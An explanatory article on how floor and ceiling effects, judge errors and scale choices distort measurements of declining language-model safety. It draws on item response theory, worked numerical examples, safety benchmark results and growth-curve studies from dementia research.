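# How floor and ceiling effects distort measurements of declining AI safety

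## Safety scores, their limits and the latent level behind them

A safety benchmark for language models is a fixed set of test prompts, most of them requests for something harmful, with a rule for deciding whether each reply is safe. The result is usually a safety score, the percentage of prompts to which the model responded safely. Near either end of the scale, a small gap in scores can mean a large relative difference in behavior. For example, models that score 99% and 99.9% look tied on a leaderboard, but at those rates the first would give 100 unsafe replies to 10,000 harmful prompts and the second would give 10, a tenfold difference from a gap of 0.9 points.

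The limits of safety scores matter most when someone wants to know whether a model is getting worse. Safety degradation is a fall in how safely a model behaves as something else increases, usually training steps, conversation turns or release number. Fine-tuning a finished model (training it further on narrower data) can weaken its refusals as the steps add up. A model that refuses harmful requests in the first turn of a conversation may comply by the thirtieth. A company may replace a model with a successor that handles harmful requests less well. In each case, the evidence is a series of safety scores, which people use to judge whether safety is declining and whether the decline is steady, sudden or slowing. Because the scores can't go below 0 or above 100, they can hide a decline or distort its shape.

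### From prompts to a percentage

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot benchmark run by MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks. The prompts cover 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and defamation. A program sends each prompt to the system under test, then passes the prompt and reply to a group of language models. It combines their verdicts to label the reply as violating the rules or not, and people check a small share of the labels. The final score is the percentage of replies that broke the rules. MLCommons keeps secret which models are in the group, because a developer who knew could use the same models as a filter and get a perfect score for a system that is not perfectly safe.

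That number falls as the safety score rises, and so does the attack success rate, which most research on attacks reports. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate as the fraction of attacks that the judge counts as successful in drawing out undesirable behavior. With one reply per harmful prompt, the safety score is 100% minus the attack success rate. Higher means safer in what follows, so an attack success rate of 3% becomes a safety score of 97%, and a floor effect in the attack success rate becomes a ceiling effect in the safety score.

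The subtraction works only if both numbers measure the same thing. Models choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an unsafe reply the next. Each prompt therefore has a probability of an unsafe reply, and the result depends on how many replies the tester collects. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an attack that collects 392 replies per prompt and succeeds if any of them is unsafe. A prompt with a 1% chance of an unsafe reply fails that test 98% of the time, since 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. If every prompt were like that, the same model would have a safety score of 99%, near the ceiling, when judged on single replies and 2%, near the floor, when judged on 392. They also tried repeated sampling on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 160 plain prompts and no attack technique. With 50 replies per prompt at a high randomness setting, the attack success rate was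 83%. An earlier team, using a similar judge, had reported 31% from single replies.

Judges' mistakes also move the ends of the scale. If α is the true attack success rate, TPR is the share of unsafe replies that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags, the measured attack success rate averages TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α), as Chouldechova and colleagues show. With a judge that catches 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 4% of safe ones, a perfectly safe model averages a safety score of 96%, and a model that never replies safely averages 10%. Those are the working limits of the test, even if the chart's axis runs from 0 to 100. The two models from the opening, whose true safety scores are 99% and 99.9%, average 95.1% and 95.9%. Their true attack success rates differ by a factor of ten, but their measured rates average 4.9% and 4.1%.

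This probably affects AILuminate. Ghosh and colleagues report that judge error is the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. They tuned the judge to miss as few unsafe replies as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. The benchmark's top grade, Excellent, allows at most 0.1% violating replies. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system earned it on either the original test or the later jailbreak version. If the judge wrongly flags more than one safe reply in a thousand, even a flawless system would usually miss the grade.

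### Out of range, or no longer changing

A ceiling effect occurs when a test can't tell test-takers apart because their scores crowd the top of the scoring range. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kg has a ceiling effect. It gives the same reading for everyone heavier than that, so someone who goes from 190 kg to 160 kg sees no change.

Ceiling effects can appear on a safety benchmark even when a model's true rate of safe responses is below 100%, because the number of prompts is finite. If the two models from the opening each answer 100 prompts and their replies are independent, the 99.9% model gets a perfect score in about 90% of runs and the 99% model in about 37%. Both therefore score 100% roughly a third of the time.

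Benchmark researchers call a related condition saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable on it and score close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. The paper reports signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 general language-model benchmarks. It uses the term stagnation when the best models are indistinguishable but score well below that limit. Stagnation may be due to the models or to noise, and the same test may well distinguish between later models. The paper acknowledges that saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart in practice, because good estimates of the noise and the true ceiling are rare.

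They compare models at one time, but the same ambiguity arises for one model over time. A model whose safety score stays at 99.8% through 500 steps of fine-tuning may have lost nothing, or it may have started so far above the level the test can measure that even a large loss leaves it near 99.8%. More prompts of the same kind help only slowly, because almost every reply will again be safe. Harder prompts distinguish these cases sooner. If the score on those is also flat, the model has probably stopped changing, at least in what the prompts measure. Similarly, when a damaged model stays at 2% for the rest of its training, only easier prompts can show whether the damage has stopped.

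### Item response theory

"Harder" and "easier" have been loose terms so far, but item response theory defines them exactly. Psychologists and educational testers developed the theory largely to compare people who had answered different questions. Raw percentages do this badly because they treat all questions as interchangeable. Item response theory instead assigns a probability to each answer, given the person and the question.

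Carried over to safety, an item is one test prompt together with its scoring rule, and a safe reply takes the place of a right answer. Each model has a latent safety level θ, which nobody observes directly and which has to come from the pattern of safe and unsafe replies. Both Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, and Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted real benchmarks in this way, with what statisticians call the two-parameter model:

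P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

P is the probability that the model responds safely to the item. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is one half.

The symbol b is the item difficulty, the latent safety level at which a model has an even chance of responding safely. Nearly every chat model refuses a one-line request for bomb-making instructions, so b is low for that prompt, say −3. Even fairly safe models often fail when the same request is wrapped in a long role-play or split into sub-questions that each look like chemistry homework, so b is high, say 3. With a set to 1, a model at θ = 0 responds safely to the first prompt with probability σ(3), about 95%, and to the second with probability σ(−3), about 5%.

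The item discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of a safe reply rises around the item's difficulty. If the hard prompt has a = 2, the chance rises from 12% for a model at θ = 2 to 88% for one at θ = 4. If a = 0.5, it rises only from 38% to 62%, so the prompt barely separates the two models. Discrimination is probably low when something besides safety decides the outcome, such as an ambiguous request or a judge that scores the topic inconsistently.

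The one-parameter form, named after Georg Rasch, gives every item the same discrimination. With a = 1, it is P = σ(θ − b). For models that answer the same items, the number of safe replies then contains all the information in the data about θ. In the two-parameter form, a safe reply to a more discriminating item counts for more, so two models with equal safety scores can end up at different latent levels. Real safety prompts seem to need the second parameter, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected equal discrimination on all eight of their benchmarks. But the Rasch form is easier to work by hand, and most of the distortions already appear in it.

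Rearranging the formula gives ln(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b). The left-hand side is the log-odds of a safe reply, measured in logits. A probability of 50% is 0 logits, 90% is 2.2, 99% is 4.6 and 99.9% is 6.9. The values are symmetric around 50%, so 10% is −2.2 and 1% is −4.6. The scale has no upper or lower end. Going from 99% to 99.9% covers 2.3 logits, the same distance as going from 50% to 91% or from 50% to 9%. Going from 50% to 50.9%, also a rise of 0.9 percentage points, covers less than 0.04 logits.

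The conversion turns a score of exactly 100% into infinity, which is useless as an estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues get finite values by assuming beforehand that the levels of models follow a bell curve, which limits how far a perfect record can raise the estimate. Also, the logit of a whole safety score can stand in for θ only if all the items have the same difficulty and discrimination. Real tests mix items that differ in both, so the curve that links the score to the latent level depends on the mixture.

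The latent scale also has an arbitrary zero point, since adding 5 to every θ and every b changes no probability. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the difficulties and discriminations depend on the group of models used in the fit and are not intrinsic properties of the prompts. Safety may also have more than one dimension. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed eight benchmarks and found three factors, which they label refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. It is safer to read θ as a model's level on one kind of test than as its safety in general.

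### Which prompts matter where

Here are the chances of a safe reply to the two example prompts, in the Rasch form, for models at five latent safety levels.

| Latent safety level θ | Easy prompt (b = −3) | Hard prompt (b = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.97% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 99.75% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| −3 | 50.0% | 0.25% |
| −5 | 11.9% | 0.03% |

Suppose fine-tuning pushes a model from θ = 5 down to θ = 3. On easy prompts, its unsafe replies rise from about 3 in 10,000 to about 25 in 10,000, so a tester would need several thousand prompts to notice the change. On hard prompts, the safety score drops by 38 points, and thirty prompts would probably show it. By contrast, a model that falls from −3 to −5 loses 38 points on the easy prompts and almost none on the hard ones, because it was already failing them. A prompt is informative mainly about models whose level is near its difficulty.

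Current frontier models score near the top of ordinary safety tests, so differences between them appear mostly on hard prompts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several frontier models earned Good or Very Good on AILuminate in standard use, but safety fell in every model tested once the prompts included jailbreaks, which are rewordings meant to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI compares GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on "challenging requests" drawn from production and human adversarial testing.

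Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports both scores near the ceiling and scores well below it. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), five recent Claude models replied harmlessly to between 98.8% and 99.7% of single prompts about suicide and self-harm. In longer conversations on the same subject, with another model playing the user, they behaved appropriately between 54% and 69% of the time. The second test plainly has room above its scores that the first lacks. The comparison is not clean, however, because the conversations have their own grading rubric and give a model more chances to fail, since it has to behave well from the first turn to the last. The conversation scores also have margins of error of 9 to 14 points, so most of the apparent spread between the five models could be noise, and a hard test needs enough items to measure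 such differences reliably.

The usual remedy for saturation is a harder benchmark, as *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes for tests of ability. A benchmark that measures degradation also needs easy prompts, such as bare requests that every healthy model refuses, because these can still separate a badly degraded model from a worse one. Without them, a model that fine-tuning has badly damaged scores close to 0% on the remaining prompts, and further damage does not show in its score. Removing easy prompts is reasonable when every model under test is in good order. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, dropped items on which all their models behaved alike, because such items contain no information about differences within that group.

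## Why a steady decline can look flat, steep or slowing

Suppose a safety test has 100 items, all with difficulty b = 0 and discrimination a = 1, and fine-tuning steadily lowers a model's latent safety level θ from +5 to −5, one logit per step. Each item has the same probability of a safe reply, σ(θ), so the expected safety score is 100·σ(θ).

| Step | Latent level θ | Expected safety score | Fall since the previous step |
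|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | 99.3 | |
| 1 | +4 | 98.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | +3 | 95.3 | 2.9 |
| 3 | +2 | 88.1 | 7.2 |
| 4 | +1 | 73.1 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 50.0 | 23.1 |
| 6 | −1 | 26.9 | 23.1 |
| 7 | −2 | 11.9 | 15.0 |
| 8 | −3 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| 9 | −4 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 10 | −5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

A tester who stops after step 1 will probably report that safety is stable. The expected fall is 1.1 points, while chance alone moves each score by about a point from run to run. The second score will equal or exceed the first in 35% of cases. Even after step 2, when the model gives seven times as many unsafe replies as it did at the start, the expected fall of 4 points is less than two standard errors.

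Someone who tests only at steps 4, 5 and 6 expects scores of 73.1, 50.0 and 26.9, which lie on a straight line, and reports a steady and alarming fall of 23 points per step. A third tester, who tests from step 6 to the end, sees falls of 15.0, 7.2, 2.9 and 1.1 points, each less than half the one before. The model is still losing one logit per step, and the falls shrink only because the score has little left to lose. Far below the items' difficulty, σ(θ) is close to e^θ, so each step divides the score by about 2.7. A tester who saw only these scores would naturally conclude, wrongly, that the damage had nearly stopped.

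The step at which the score falls fastest depends on the difficulty of the items, so the steep fall around step 5 need not mark a tipping point in the model's safety. If all the items had b = 3, the steepest fall would come around step 2, and if they all had b = −3, it would come around step 8, even with the same model losing safety at the same rate. Spreading out the difficulties makes the fall more even, which is one reason to design tests that way.

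### Why small changes disappear near the limits

The test characteristic curve gives a test's expected score at each latent level. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* constructs it by adding up the items' probabilities. In one of the textbook's exercises, five Rasch items with b = 0 produce a curve with the same shape as a single item's. The test above is a longer version of that exercise. As θ rises, the curve approaches the number of items but never reaches it.

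How much the score responds to a change in θ depends on the slope of this curve. For one item, write z = a(θ − b), so that P = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The derivative of P with respect to z is e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))². This equals P(1 − P), because 1 − P = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)). A change of one logit in θ changes z by a, so the slope of the item's curve is aP(1 − P), and the slope of the whole test is the sum over its items:

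slope = Σ aP(1 − P)

A shallow slope would do little harm if the scores hardly varied from run to run. What matters for precision is the size of the slope relative to the noise. A single reply, counted as 1 if safe and 0 if not, has variance P(1 − P). Its information about θ is the squared slope divided by that variance, [aP(1 − P)]²/[P(1 − P)], which simplifies to a²P(1 − P). For independent items the contributions add up:

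test information = Σ a²P(1 − P)

The standard error of the estimated level is 1 divided by the square root of the test information. Here are the values for the example, with the noise given as the standard deviation of the score.

| Latent level θ | Slope (points per logit) | Noise in the score (points) | Standard error of θ (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| +3 or −3 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.47 |
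| +5 or −5 | 0.66 | 0.8 | 1.23 |

Sensitivity and precision fall together because both formulas contain P(1 − P), which is largest when P is one half and approaches zero as P nears 0 or 1. The noise in the score shrinks too, but only with the square root of P(1 − P). Between θ = 0 and θ = 5, the noise falls to a sixth and the slope to less than a thirty-seventh, so the standard error of the latent level grows sixfold. On a chart, a series that varies between 98% and 100% has small error bars in percentage points and looks like a precise measurement of a model that isn't changing, but the latent level could be almost anywhere above about 3.

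The same textbook gives the example of an examinee who answers only three items, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. The estimate is about 0.3 with a standard error of 1.23, which the book describes as the best that can be expected from three items. A model at θ = 5 gets the same standard error from 100 items. To reach the standard error of 0.20 that the test achieves in the middle of its range, a tester would need about 3,760 items with b = 0, or 100 items with b = 5.

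More discriminating items don't solve this. If every item had a = 2, the test information at θ = 0 would quadruple, but at θ = 3 it would drop from 4.5 to 1.0, because the chance of a safe reply would already be 99.75%. High discrimination concentrates a test's precision around the difficulties of its items, so a test whose items are all highly discriminating and similar in difficulty reaches its floor and ceiling sooner.

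### What follows from a perfect score

The chance of a perfect score on the example test is under 1% at θ = 3, 16% at θ = 4, about 51% at θ = 5 (0.9933¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.51), 78% at θ = 6 and more than 99% at θ = 10. A perfect score is therefore good evidence against low levels of θ but almost no evidence against very high ones. A model that fell from θ = 10 to θ = 5 would get perfect scores both before and after the drop about half the time.

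The logit of a perfect score is infinite because the higher the level a statistician proposes for the test-taker, the better it fits the data, with no upper limit. According to the textbook, estimation programs handle this by dropping test-takers with perfect scores from the analysis and printing a row of asterisks. This would distort a study of declining safety, because the perfect scores are likely to come from the safest models at the start of the series. Dropping them lowers the average starting level and makes the decline look smaller.

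Wright (1998), in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, lists eight ways to assign a finite logit value to an extreme score. One treats a perfect score as half a point short of perfect, so 100 out of 100 becomes 99.5, or 5.3 logits. A variant subtracts a third of a point and gives 5.7. The next score down, 99, is 4.6 logits. A model that drops from 100 to 99 because of a single reply therefore loses 0.7 logits under the first convention and 1.1 under the second. Any claim about how fast a decline began is unreliable if the series starts with perfect scores.

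All eight methods assume that nobody would give someone a test that was irrelevant to them, so the true level should be only slightly outside the test's range. This is reasonable for a schoolchild whose teacher chose the test, but doubtful for a new frontier model tested on a benchmark written for models several generations older. Statisticians can also model the limit directly, as researchers do with memory tests in dementia, but they still have to assume something about what lies beyond it.

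A perfect score does put an upper limit on the failure rate. If each of n independent trials has probability p of an unsafe reply, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, and it is lower for any larger p. With 100 items, the unsafe rate is therefore at most about 3% at 95% confidence, which puts θ at 3.5 or above. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set of harmful requests, the limit is 0.6%.

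The usefulness of such a result depends on which rates are being compared. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a model with a given unsafe rate to one with half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely from the safer model. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean run can't double the odds in favor of the safer model once the higher rate is below about 14 in a million.

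One unsafe reply in 520 can be evidence for a higher or a lower rate, depending on which rates are compared. It favors 0.1% over 0.05%, but it also favors 0.5% over 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five unsafe replies on average. A tester who sees the first unsafe reply after a run of perfect scores should make this comparison before reporting that a decline has started.

The 3/n bound also requires independent trials, and repeated replies to the same prompt are usually not independent. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes four models that answered each prompt three times. On average 14.4% of replies failed, yet 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. If every reply had carried the same 14.4% risk, only about 63% of pairs would have had none. A small number of prompts produced most of the failures,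 some of them in all three replies. Three safe replies to each of 100 prompts are therefore much weaker evidence than one safe reply to each of 300 prompts, and n should be closer to 100 than to 300.

Published zeros can be even vaguer. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines what AI developers report and notes that a 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule does not show that nothing went wrong. An attack success rate of 0%, rounded to a whole number, could mean no unsafe replies in 50 attempts or 49 in 10,000. Only the first is a true zero, but its upper bound is about 6%, ten times that of the second.

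### False limits from judge error

So far the judge has made no mistakes. Rewritten for safety scores, the earlier formula for judge error is as follows, where s is the true score as a proportion, f the share of safe replies that the judge wrongly flags, and m the share of unsafe replies that it misses:

observed score = m + (1 − f − m)s

This puts a false ceiling at 1 − f and a false floor at m. For the earlier example judge, with f = 4% and m = 10%, these are 96% and 10%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the bias changes direction at s = m/(m + f), which is about 71% for this judge. The judge makes models look less safe than they are above that point and safer than they are below it. In the worked example, the total fall shrinks from 98.7 points to 84.8.

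Because the formula is linear, a judge with constant error rates shrinks every fall in percentage points by the same factor and leaves the shape of the decline unchanged. Converting the observed scores to logits to undo this compression distorts the shape. As the true logit θ falls from 5 to 4 to 3, the observed scores are 95.4%, 94.5% and 91.9%, and their logits are 3.0, 2.8 and 2.4. From θ = 5 to θ = 0, the successive falls are 0.20, 0.40, 0.64, 0.81 and 0.87 logits, so a steady decline appears to accelerate. The logit transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so it doesn't remove the compression near the actual limits of 10% and 96%.

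Judge error also reduces precision, mostly at the ends of the range. In the middle, the standard error of θ rises only from 0.20 to 0.23 logits. At θ = 5 it rises from 1.23 to about 3.7, because the few real failures are now mixed with about four false alarms per hundred replies. At θ = −5 it reaches 5.4. A judge that looks quite accurate overall can therefore make a test useless in practice for tracking a model near either end of the range.

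If f and m are known, the formula can be solved for s, giving s = (observed score − m)/(1 − f − m). Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, which dates from 1978, with f and m estimated from replies that people have also labeled. It removes the bias on average, but dividing by 1 − f − m magnifies the noise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then small. Even with the fairly good judge above, the corrected score of a model at θ = 5 would exceed 100% in about a third of 100-item runs.

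The labeled replies also add uncertainty. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where the judge has error rates of 10% and 30%, narrowing the confidence interval to 10 percentage points takes about 200 labeled replies, even with unlimited test prompts. In the worked example, every model above θ = 3 has a true score between 95.3% and 100%, so an interval that wide could contain all of their scores.

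*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its judge missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones when checked against human labels. If those rates held throughout the benchmark, no system could show an unsafe rate below 37.9% on average. But the reported average unsafe rates for eight systems were 11.1% on plain prompts and 18.7% on jailbreak prompts. Correcting the jailbreak figure for the judge's error rates gives an impossible safety score of 142%.

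The error rates from the labeled replies don't carry over to the whole benchmark. The labeled set came from 15 prompts, 10 attacks and 12 systems, and Maple and colleagues stress that jailbreak replies are much harder to judge than ordinary ones. They also acknowledge that the judge's error may vary across attacks, hazards and systems. If it does, the benchmark has no single false ceiling, and correcting scores with one pair of error rates may make them less accurate.

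Judge errors that vary from model to model can create apparent differences in safety where there are none. Chouldechova and colleagues cite two judges that often labeled Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also cite judges that counted meaningless output as a successful attack. This is a particular risk for studies of degradation, since fine-tuning that damages a model may make it less coherent as well as less safe. The judge's false alarms would then increase with more training steps, and the safety score would fall even if the model gave no more harmful help than before.

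Such errors can be large enough to reverse a ranking. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after each was multiplied by the share of the judge's verdicts of success that were correct.

Item response models can represent such false limits with extra parameters that keep an item's curve from reaching 0 or 1. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried them on eight safety benchmarks. Adding a lower limit improved a common measure of fit that penalizes complexity on only one benchmark, and adding an upper limit as well helped on none. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that the judges were accurate, because false alarms that cluster on particular prompts could make those prompts appear more difficult or less discriminating.

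### Is the logit scale any better?

One objection is that the decline in the example was steady only because it was measured in logits, and other scales describe the same replies equally well.

Safety can be measured as the odds of a safe reply to one of the test's items, e^θ. The model's levels are then 148, 55, 20, 7.4, 2.7, 1 and so on down to 0.007. On this scale, 63% of the whole decline happens in the first step, and each later step is smaller. Safety can also be measured as the odds of an unsafe reply, e^(−θ), with a minus sign in front so that higher still means safer. On that scale, the level barely changes for several steps, and 63% of the decline comes in the last one. If the item formula is rewritten to match, each version predicts exactly the same probability for every reply, so no amount of data from the test could favor one over another.

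The objection is correct, and it applies to any strictly increasing rescaling. Any series of levels that falls at every step becomes a straight line under some such rescaling. Psychometricians still disagree about which scale to use. *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales* (2024) proposes measuring latent traits in bits. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) compares a bounded trait scale with the usual unbounded one and finds only small differences in how well they measure, some favoring each scale. It describes the choice between a bounded and an unbounded trait as theoretical rather than empirical.

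Switching from one increasing scale to another preserves the order of safety levels, so a model that is less safe at step 6 than at step 5 is less safe on every such scale. It also preserves the direction of a change, a reversal of direction, and a true plateau, in which the latent level stays the same. A genuine jump remains a jump on any continuous scale, although it can be hard to distinguish from a steep slope when measurements are taken only at intervals. If two models start from the same level, the one that ends lower has fallen further on every increasing scale.

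*Microstate Response Model* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which a tester trusts neither the ordering of the items nor their weights. Only a full score and a zero score are then certain to remain the highest and lowest under every increasing rescoring. The paper therefore requires that a higher latent level θ always make a full score more likely and a zero score less likely. It argues that without some such condition, θ would be a coordinate that improves the fit, not a measurement scale. The condition fixes the direction of the scale but not the distances between levels.

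Rescaling the scores can change whether a decline looks "linear", "slowing" or "accelerating", because these words compare the sizes of falls that started from different levels. The same problem affects claims such as "the model lost most of its safety in the first 100 steps", and comparisons of declines between groups that began at different scores.

In the MLCommons results, jailbreaks raised the unsafe rate from 8.9% to 20.5% for prompts about non-violent crimes and from 5.2% to 14.8% for prompts about child sexual exploitation. The first rise is larger in percentage points (11.6 against 9.6), but the second is larger in logits (1.15 against 0.97). Both rates rose on either scale, but the data don't show which safeguard the jailbreaks weakened more. The difference between the two rises may also be noise, because the plain-prompt rates rest on only 192 replies per hazard.

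Still, the logit scale has an advantage that most alternatives lack. In the Rasch model, losing one logit divides the odds of a safe reply by e, about 2.7, on every item and from every starting level. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, use a related property called specific objectivity. Performance depends only on the difference between a model's ability and an item's difficulty, so the difficulties stay comparable across suitable groups of models, apart from a constant shift. "One logit per step" therefore means the same thing whether the test contains easy or hard prompts, while the meaning of "ten points per step" depends on the prompts, as the moving tipping point in the worked example shows.

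This advantage holds only if the Rasch model is roughly right. Wang and colleagues chose the one-parameter form because richer models weaken the property, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected the assumption of equal discrimination on all their benchmarks. When discriminations are unequal, losing one logit divides the odds for an item by e^a, where a is the item's discrimination. This factor varies between items but, for any one item, is the same at every starting level. If the items' curves had quite different shapes, there might be no scale on which equal steps meant the same thing for every item.

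It seems best to use the logit by default when asking whether a process is still eroding a model's safety at the same rate, and to name the scale in any claim about the shape of the decline. Readers can't check a claim that the loss of safety is slowing without knowing the scale, because the score can fall more slowly while its logit falls at a constant rate. If a score goes from 88% to 50% to 40%, the fall slows in both percentage points and logits, so the slowdown at least isn't due to the ordinary compression near the limits.

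### When raw harm rates are the right scale

For some purposes the percentage is what people need. Users and third parties experience harmful replies individually, so the number of such replies matters. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number as the volume of requests multiplied by the failure rate. Suppose a service receives a million requests like those in the worked example. The step from θ = 5 to θ = 4 raises the expected number of unsafe replies from 6,700 to 18,000, an increase of about 11,300. The step from θ = 0 to θ = −1 adds 231,000. The two steps are equal in logits, but anyone responsible for the consequences should regard the second as about twenty times worse.

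Raw rates are the right scale for estimating harm, comparing it with a legal or contractual limit, or deciding how many human reviewers a service needs.

A failure rate can be used to estimate expected incidents only if the prompts resemble what people actually send and the definition of failure matches the harm in question. The failure rate on a set of elaborate jailbreaks is a poor guide to the number of harmful replies on an ordinary day. The definition of failure matters because models can fail in different ways. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* reports on tests that collected 9,000 replies per model. In those tests, 6.1% of the replies from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, were gibberish. Google's Gemma produced almost no gibberish but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time. How the two compare on expected incidents depends on whether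 gibberish counts as a failure, and a company worried about dangerous instructions would probably exclude it.

The choice of scale can affect a developer's decision to stop fine-tuning. A developer who watches only harm counts would see little reason to stop at step 1, which adds 11,300 unsafe replies per million requests. But in logits, the model's score has already fallen as much as it will in the later step from 50% to 27%. If it keeps falling at that rate, large increases in unsafe replies are only a few steps away.

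## Memory tests in dementia and a simulated growth study

The worked example fixed the true decline in advance, but nobody knows the true course of a real model's safety, just as nobody knows the true course of a person's memory. Researchers who study aging and dementia can address this by simulating people whose true course they chose themselves, or by giving real people a second test that is less prone to floor and ceiling effects and checking whether both tests show the same course.

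### Steady growth under a ceiling

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, simulated scores for 200 people on five occasions and repeated the simulation 500 times. On average, people started at 7.5 points and gained 5.0 points in four equal steps of 1.25. Starting scores and gains varied from person to person but were unrelated, so high starters gained as much on average as low starters. The researchers then imposed a ceiling of 15, 14 or 13 points, replacing every score above the ceiling with the ceiling value.

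They analyzed the scores with a latent growth curve model, a standard tool for repeated measurements:

score of one person on occasion t = b₀ + A(t)·b₁ + noise

b₀ is the person's starting level, and b₁ is their total change over the five occasions. A(t) is the share of that change completed by occasion t, so it runs from 0 on the first occasion to 1 on the last. The true shares in between are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, but the analysis estimated them from the data so that any bend in the line would show.

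| | No ceiling | Ceiling 15 | Ceiling 14 | Ceiling 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at the ceiling on the last occasion | none | 18% | 29% | 43% |
| Estimated total change (truth: 5.0) | 5.01 | 4.75 | 4.52 | 4.16 |
| Estimated shares on occasions 2, 3 and 4 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.26, 0.53, 0.78 | 0.28, 0.55, 0.80 | 0.29, 0.57, 0.82 |
| Estimated correlation of start and change (truth: 0) | 0.00 | −0.24 | −0.41 | −0.60 |
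| Runs that correctly chose a straight line over a curve | 95.4% | 34.2% | 2.2% | 0% |

Under the lowest ceiling, the estimated gains are 1.21, 1.16, 1.04 and 0.75 points, so steady growth looks like slowing growth. The bottom row of the table comes from a standard significance test comparing a linear model with a quadratic one. With the ceiling at 13, the test rejected the straight line in all 500 runs. The smallest test value in any run was 14.4, and 9.5 is enough to reject at the 5% level. A researcher who followed the usual procedure would have reported, with high confidence, a slowdown that didn't exist.

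The false correlation arises because people who start high reach the ceiling early, and the test can't measure the rest of their gain. A psychologist who found a correlation as strong as −0.60 would probably look for reasons why weaker performers catch up.

A ceiling can distort results even when the average score is comfortably below it. The average true score on the last occasion was 12.5, below even the lowest ceiling, and the bias came entirely from people in the upper part of the distribution. With the ceiling at 15, only 18% of people reached it on the last occasion and hardly any did on the first three, yet the test still gave the wrong shape in about two thirds of runs. Wang and colleagues advise caution whenever more than 20% of people reach the maximum on any occasion.

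The simulated people were improving toward the ceiling, whereas a safety study usually follows a decline away from it. Reversing the order of the averages shows how such a decline would look. A steady loss of 1.25 points from one measurement to the next would appear as losses of 0.75, 1.04, 1.16 and 1.21 points, so the decline would seem to accelerate.

### Counting a top score as "at least this much"

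Wang and colleagues tried dropping everyone who ever reached the ceiling. This made the shape and the correlation less biased but the starting level more biased, because it removed mostly high scorers. They also tried treating the ceiling scores as missing, which hardly helped. Those scores were missing because they were high, whereas ordinary methods for missing data assume that a score's absence doesn't depend on the score itself after accounting for the other data.

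The remedy that worked was a Tobit model, named after the economist James Tobin, who proposed the basic version in 1958. It treats a score at the ceiling as a statement that the true score is at least that high. Suppose the growth curve predicts a score of μ for a person on some occasion, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the ceiling is c. Each score y then contributes one of two terms to the likelihood, the quantity that the analyst maximizes to find the best-fitting curve:

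- if y is below c: f((y − μ)/σ)/σ, the normal density at the observed score
- if y equals c: 1 − F((c − μ)/σ), the probability of a true score of c or more

Here f is the standard normal density and F is the cumulative probability that goes with it.

An analyst can learn a good deal about the scores above the ceiling from the share of people at it. On the last occasion of the simulation, the true scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 12.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.7, which puts 43% of people at 13 or higher, the share Wang and colleagues report. An analyst who sees 43% of people at the ceiling of 13, and the lower part of a bell curve below it, can work out where the hidden upper part is.

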